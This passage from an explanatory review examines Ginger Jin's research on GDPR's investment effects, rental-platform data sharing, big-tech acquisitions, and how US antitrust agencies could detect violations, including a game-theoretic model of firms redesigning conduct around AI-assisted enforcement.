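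Even an exact figure for the lost investment would not show whether the law did more good than harm, because the studies don't measure what Europeans gained from better protection. They also count every lost deal as a loss, though Jin says some data businesses make money by leaving the risks to their customers, and society may be better off with fewer of those. The data end in 2019, so they can't show whether investors came back once they understood the rules. If uncertainty caused much of the decline, clearer rules might have protected people just as well while deterring less investment.

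### Making rental platforms share data

Data regulation can also require firms to share more data. *Can Data Regulation Reshape the Short-Term Rental Market* (Jin, Wagman and Zhong, 2024) examines whether platforms such as Airbnb give data to local governments trying to regulate holiday lets. Its findings suggest that a city may need detailed and timely data to register and monitor every listing.

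In *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation*, Jin, Wagman and Zhong (2024) studied Chicago, which allowed short-term rentals but limited them, taxed them and required hosts to register. They found that active Airbnb listings fell by 16.4 percent in two years compared with three other cities. The fall was statistically significant only after the platforms started sending the city detailed data. This fits the argument that data matter for enforcement, but hosts may also have needed time to react to the new rules, and the evidence comes from only one city.

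The researchers also found fewer burglaries near buildings that used a new power to ban such rentals. Airbnb revenue fell more in areas where hotels earned more, so the rules may also have affected competition between hosts and hotels. The EU now has a similar requirement that platforms send national authorities in its member states monthly reports of nights booked and guest numbers, according to Rental Scale-Up's *EU Short-Term Rental Data Sharing Goes Live*. Neighbours may benefit from better enforcement, but hosts give up some privacy to the government.

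### Large firms and the companies they buy

Jin objects to breaking up big technology firms just for their size, but her objection doesn't rule out breaking up a firm that has abused its position. She doesn't focus on size because small organisations can also misuse data, and they may have less of a reputation to lose. She cites research showing that someone could track a person's location through mobile advertising for as little as $1,000. She thinks this kind of misuse is arguably more dangerous to the person targeted than mass marketing by a large company.

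Her research on mergers also suggests that the biggest technology firms are less unusual than their critics say. *How Do Top Acquirers Compare in Technology Mergers* (Jin, Leccese and Wagman, 2022) compares the technology companies that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft bought from 2010 to 2020 with those that other leading buyers acquired. The five bought more companies per firm than other groups of top buyers, though the top 25 private equity firms came to outpace them. The five also bought younger, more consumer-facing companies.

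The five and other top buyers increasingly bought companies in the same product categories. The researchers found no evidence that fewer new buyers entered a category after one of the five bought a company there. They concluded that these purchases don't shield the five from competition with one another or with other firms buying in the same categories.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a count of buyers doesn't show whether customers ended up with fewer or worse products. According to Spiegel and Waldfogel, Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch studied 175 purchases by the same five firms between 2015 and 2017 and found that they usually discontinued the products of the companies they bought. The firms may have wanted to get rid of rivals, or just to get the staff or the technology.

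Jin was a research consultant to Amazon when the merger paper came out. Wagman's slides for the paper list an affiliation with the Data Catalyst Institute, and he thanks Data Catalyst for supporting the GDPR studies.

*M&A and Technological Expansion*, by the same team of Jin, Leccese and Wagman, looks beyond the five firms to public companies on North American stock exchanges. Most of the technology companies they acquired were outside their core business, and the buyers were partly responding to stronger competition in that business. So a purchase in a new area can indicate that the buyer faces more competition in its core business.

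In *Serial Acquisitions in Tech*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) studied firms that make several purchases in the same or neighbouring categories. Such purchases made up about a quarter to a third of technology deals in which the buyer gained majority control between 2010 and 2023. The researchers also found that, for the five platforms and other top technology buyers, adding up a buyer's related deals instead of reviewing each one alone would mainly bring antitrust agencies deals that were too small to report or had incomplete values. Jin's opposition to break-ups based on size is therefore compatible with closer scrutiny of what big firms buy.

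### Acquisti's criticism

Alessandro Acquisti, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks economists have misread or dismissed what other fields know about privacy. In *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads* (2024), he argues that economists still tend to treat privacy as hiding information, as Posner did. Many other social scientists see it as control over the boundary between oneself and others, which includes choosing to share. In this view, someone who tells a friend a secret has not given up her privacy, but the friend violates it by repeating the secret.

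The definition affects how researchers interpret evidence. In one study, some HIV patients rejected electronic records that would have helped clinics trace them and keep them in treatment. Acquisti thinks these patients had too little privacy, whereas another reader might conclude that too much privacy can lead to deaths. In his view, the patients couldn't trust that others would use the data only for their treatment, and more of them might have shared it if they could.

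Acquisti credits Jin and Stivers with recognising in their 2017 paper that consumers want control, but criticises them for defining a privacy outcome as a restriction on information. Stivers replied, in a comment that appears in Acquisti's 2023 draft, that they had separated outcomes from control to show that concealment isn't the issue. That is a good answer for the 2017 paper, which recommends protecting people's control.

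Acquisti also complains that economists concentrate on the costs of privacy regulation and neglect the harms of privacy violations, which is harder to answer. Jin's chapter is largely about harm to consumers, so the complaint isn't fair to her work as a whole, but it does apply to the GDPR studies. They count lost deals and don't measure the trust that might lead people to share more. Acquisti cites Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, who found that people were more willing to have genetic tests when state law gave them control over who else could see the results.

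### The case for stricter platform rules

Jin's own analysis provides much of the best case for stricter rules. If customers can't see what a platform does with their data and nobody can trace the harm, neither competition nor lawsuits will do much to discipline the platform. Limiting what it collects may therefore be better. In 2024 the FTC recommended that social media and streaming services collect only necessary data, delete old data and share less with affiliates.

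Some advocates would rather rely on competition law. Hanley and Montoya (2022) argue in *Privacy Protections Through Antitrust Enforcement* for using it against Google and Meta. But Bamberger and Corren (2026) argue in *Untangling Privacy and Competition* that competition law works against privacy because its analysis consistently puts corporate interests ahead of consumer protection. Alexander (2021) argues in *Privacy and Antitrust at the Crossroads of Big Tech* that antitrust can only be part of a broader solution. If Bamberger and Corren are right, separate privacy rules are necessary even where antitrust enforcement is strong.

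The main objection to strict privacy rules is that they can protect the platforms from competition, because large firms can afford to comply and need less data from others. Apple's limits on tracking by apps provide some evidence on both sides, although they are a company policy. *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Privacy Regulation for Consumer Marketing* reports that fraud complaints seem to have fallen, but product prices and market concentration rose. Apple's policy restricts data that smaller firms get from elsewhere, whereas a rule against a large platform combining data from its different services would put more of the burden on the platform.

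## How agencies should enforce the rules

Any rule for platforms depends on an agency that notices when a firm breaks it. In *Towards A Technological Overhaul of American Antitrust*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2022) argue that the two US antitrust agencies, the FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ), lack the means to detect violations well. They want the agencies to improve their data, tools and staff before lawmakers rewrite the law.

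The byline identifies D. Daniel Sokol as a professor of law and business at the University of Southern California and a senior advisor at White & Case, a law firm. It lists only university posts for Jin, though she was a research consultant to Amazon at the time. Large technology firms have an obvious interest in delaying new antitrust laws, though these ties don't make the argument wrong.

### Better tools before new laws

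Economists disagree about whether US markets have become less competitive. Jin and her two coauthors cite one study that found the average price rose from 21 percent above marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) in 1980 to 61 percent above it in 2016. They cite another that found concentration has fallen since 1994 if markets are defined by product instead of by industry. They think the agencies know too little to say whether weak enforcement is to blame for any decline in competition. They also think that sweeping legal change without better information could make policy swing from one administration to the next and discourage investment.

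Market data is the first of their four examples of what the agencies lack. The agencies generally didn't subscribe to databases such as PitchBook and Crunchbase, which track start-up deals, and they didn't talk regularly with venture investors, so they knew little about how investors value a start-up or why they sell it to a large firm. The FTC had studied purchases by five big technology companies, but Jin's merger research shows that other buyers were also very active.

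Technical staff also had too little standing. Neither agency had a technology unit equal in status to its lawyers and economists, so technologists joined investigations only occasionally. Economists had once been in a similar position, but after both agencies gave them their own units and reporting lines, they pushed the lawyers to tie legal theories to actual economic harm. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) already had a unit of data scientists working alongside its case teams.

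The third example is the 6(b) study, an FTC inquiry that orders firms to supply information for research, outside any particular case. Such a study could in principle cover a whole industry, but the Paperwork Reduction Act limits it to nine respondents unless the FTC goes through a long approval process. The FTC can publish only aggregate findings, and confidentiality rules make it hard to share individual firms' answers with the DOJ. But Congress can request those answers, which gives firms a reason to fight over the questions. The FTC can instead send investigative demands to individual firms, but the answers are harder to compare, and firms then cite the extra burden when they resist a 6(b) study.

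Finally, the FTC received consumer complaints in real time but didn't analyse them as they arrived. Few staff looked for new patterns. The agency used the complaints mostly to justify cases it had already opened, or for public summaries that were too infrequent to help much against scams that spread in weeks.

Most of the proposed remedies follow from these examples. The agencies should license commercial data, build a proper technology group, improve the complaint system and rely less on outside vendors, because even small software changes now require new funding. They should also share more data with researchers and do more studies not tied to a case. The authors also propose regular off-the-record discussions with companies, modelled loosely on a British scheme that lets financial firms test new products under supervision. These discussions might build trust, as they hope, but would also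 give companies a private way to influence the people who may later investigate them.

Some of this requires legislation. The authors ask Congress to help the agencies collect information regularly and on a large scale, and to let them generate and publish more data. The nine-respondent limit is set by statute, so the agencies can't fix it with better software.

### The case for changing the law

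Better detection tools are of limited use against harmful conduct that is legal. Jin and colleagues suggest using machine learning to find tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high by reacting to each other without making an agreement. But *Personalized Competition Law*, an article on AI and market governance, points out that tacit collusion is typically legal, as is charging customers different prices.

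The legal limits on competitors using the same pricing software are also unsettled in the courts, as the law firm Goodwin notes in Mondaq's *Antitrust Authorities Rethink Coordination for the Digital Age*. The DOJ increasingly argues that if competitors can't legally coordinate prices through a person, they can't do it through an algorithm either. More data might help the government prove what the software did, but judges or lawmakers still have to decide whether it was unlawful.

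In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (2024), University of Michigan law professor Daniel Crane predicts that AI and other new technologies will erode the assumptions behind antitrust law. If he is right, an agency that applies existing law more efficiently will still be asking some of the wrong questions.

*Antitrust & AI supply chains* reports that many competition officials have admitted their agencies missed or underestimated how digital markets would come to favour a few winners. This supports the diagnosis in the 2022 article, but it is also an argument for acting early. *Synthetic futures and competition law* says regulators often intervene before harm occurs or scientists agree about it because they fear that reducing the threat later will be difficult and costly.

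Britain has improved its tools and changed its law. In June 2026 the CMA used new powers to impose its first AI-related requirement on Google, covering how Google may use publishers' content in its AI search summaries. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Act First, Learn Later* objects that regulators in several countries are intervening before any agency has shown, in a final decision open to appeal, that the conduct harms competition. Gathering evidence first, as Jin prefers, avoids that mistake but risks leaving a harmful practice in place while the agency learns about it.

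### Jin on enforcement under Biden

At a 2023 Technology Policy Institute panel, *A Biden Administration Antitrust Midterm Report Card*, Jin praised the administration's antitrust agencies for hiring the economists Susan Athey and Aviv Nevo, as well as data engineers and data scientists. She also welcomed their interest in how mergers affect quality and variety, not just price. She called the FTC's report on acquisitions by big technology firms a good start, but she wanted the agencies to watch such deals in real time, particularly series of small purchases that might add up to market power.

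She was less impressed by how the agencies chose and argued their cases. She said the "current rhetoric-heavy approach" would not show where to draw the line between harmful and beneficial acquisitions. She wanted studies of past mergers to establish who was harmed, how they were harmed, and whether the benefits outweighed the harm. In her view, Facebook's growth after it bought Instagram and WhatsApp was not enough to condemn those deals. She was glad that the United States was moving more slowly than Europe, because this gave economists, lawyers and legislators time to argue about which direction to take.

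Some of her criticism was weaker. She worried that some of the FTC's actions had put its authority at risk. She cited a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that took away one of its ways of recovering money, and mentioned a pending case about its in-house proceedings, evidently *Axon v. FTC*. Both disputes began before Biden took office, so his appointees didn't start them. She also suggested that new restrictions on attending academic events had hurt staff morale, but called this "just my guess".

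Carl Shapiro, a former chief economist of the DOJ's antitrust division, agreed with her about building expertise but put more weight on court precedents, because they last. He thought the administration's defeats had set back efforts to strengthen enforcement. Jin agreed that losing cases that lack a credible theory of harm and supporting facts sets bad precedents. This point adds to the 2022 article, which focuses more on what agencies know than on how they persuade judges.

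### What the agencies have changed

By the time of the panel, the FTC had created an Office of Technology. It planned to hire about 12 people, roughly doubling its in-house technologists, according to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. The office was still on the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025) that December. But when the FTC (2026) described its work to a Senate committee, it listed four components: the competition, consumer protection and economics bureaus, and the policy planning office. The Office of Technology's absence from that list suggests that technologists still don't have the equal standing that Jin and her co-authors wanted.

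The FTC's budget request for fiscal 2026 also proposed cutting the equivalent of 51 full-time posts from the competition bureau and 32 from consumer protection, according to National Law Review's *FTC's Proposed Budget Trims Staff* (2025). Technical experts are hard to hire in any case because private firms pay more. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Antitrust Regulator* argues that agencies need some in-house expertise even if contractors build their systems, which supports the 2022 article's warning about vendors.

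Many foreign agencies have moved in the direction that Jin and her co-authors recommend. *Computational Antitrust*, a review of reports from 25 competition agencies, found that all of them already use AI. Canada's digital enforcement branch has 55 members, and Chile's agency monitors more than 80,000 products for unusual prices. The most common specific use is looking for bid-rigging, in which companies secretly agree who will win a contract. Bidding data are easy to analyse, and the review warns that agencies may come to focus on violations that algorithms can find and neglect others that are equally harmful. In *Generative AI Use by Competition Authorities*, May (2026) recommends that agencies' leaders limit risky uses and plan how to expand useful ones.

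### A model of firms that adapt

A firm can also change its behaviour once it knows what the agency is looking for. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) study this problem in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, using a mathematical model and no field data.

In the model, a regulator first commits to a detection technology, and a firm then decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and sanctions the conduct, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign it. The redesigned version is still a violation, but the regulator has to detect it again. The regulator can impose sanctions only up to a limit.

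The model has three equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither the firm nor the regulator would gain by changing its strategy alone. In the first, full compliance, the firm never causes the harm. In the second, harm until recognition, the firm causes harm until the regulator recognises and sanctions the conduct. In the third, persistent redesign, the firm changes the conduct after every sanction and the harm continues.

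AI-augmented monitoring, a regulator's use of AI to detect possible violations, can end persistent redesign, but only if the regulator's investment crosses a threshold. In a hypothetical example, a firm earns $100,000 a week from a harmful practice, pays a $400,000 fine each time the regulator catches it, and spends $600,000 on each redesign. Starting the practice is profitable if the first version lasts more than four weeks. A redesign is profitable only if the new version lasts more than ten weeks, because its earnings must cover both the redesign and the next fine.

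| Time to catch each version | What the firm does | Cases in 60 weeks | Weeks of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 weeks | Keeps redesigning | 2 | 60 |
| 15 weeks | Keeps redesigning | 4 | 60 |
| 8 weeks | Stops after the first fine | 1 | 8 |
| 3 weeks | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

If the regulator cuts its detection time from 30 weeks to 15, it has twice as many cases and prevents no harm. Jin and colleagues call this congestion. Spending on AI starts to reduce harm only when the regulator can catch each version in less than ten weeks. They show that AI can move the firm from persistent redesign to harm until recognition, which is a more modest result than the last row of the table because some harm still happens before the regulator steps in.

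The firm can use AI too. If AI cuts the cost of a redesign to $100,000, a new version pays for itself after five weeks. A regulator that takes eight weeks could have stopped the firm before the cost fell, but now the firm keeps redesigning. The firm's own AI therefore raises the investment threshold.

Higher penalties could also stop the firm. With a $1 million fine, a regulator that takes 15 weeks to act would end the practice after the first sanction, because a redesign and the next fine would cost $1.6 million, while the new version would earn only $1.5 million. Lawmakers can raise many of the limits on penalties, so the model gives some support to changing the law. The wording of orders matters too, because the LabMD ruling pushes the FTC towards specific orders, which firms may find easier to design around.

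### When reviewers can't keep up

Catching violations quickly also depends on the people who check what the AI finds. Suppose an agency's reviewers can check 100 flags a week. If the AI flags 60 real violations and 40 false positives (lawful conduct flagged by mistake), the reviewers can check everything and confirm all 60 violations. If it flags the same 60 violations and 240 false positives, only one flag in five is real, and reviewers who choose at random confirm about 20.

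Flagging more cases doesn't solve this if the share of false positives stays the same. With 120 real violations and 480 false positives, the reviewers would still confirm only about 20 violations. To confirm all 60 in the earlier case, the agency would need three times as many reviewers or a system that made fewer mistakes. Jin and colleagues conclude that when review capacity is the bottleneck, the false positive rate matters as much as how intensively the agency looks for violations. The backlog also gives firms more time to profit from each version, so a regulator that had crossed the threshold could fall back below it.

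An accurate system also has to look for what regulators want to find, which is illegal conduct, as the title of an interview study with them makes plain (*What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, 2026). Some academic tools search websites for deceptive design, such as a hidden cancel button, but a manipulative page isn't always illegal.

Firms can redesign deals as well as software. In an "acquihire", a large company hires a start-up's team without buying the start-up. The DOJ's acting antitrust chief called these deals a "red flag" designed to avoid merger review, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), and the FTC's chairman said his agency would examine how companies structure them. If the DOJ official is right, companies have responded to merger rules much as the firm in the model responds to a sanction.

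A law article built on the same ideas, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, argues that existing agencies should get faster at recognising new versions of old conduct, and that frustration with slow, case-by-case enforcement shouldn't automatically lead to broad rules set in advance. Faster recognition is a sensible priority for phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where the law is fairly clear and the offenders keep changing their methods. It is less convincing as a priority for pricing algorithms, because an agency could recognise every new version and still lose in court.
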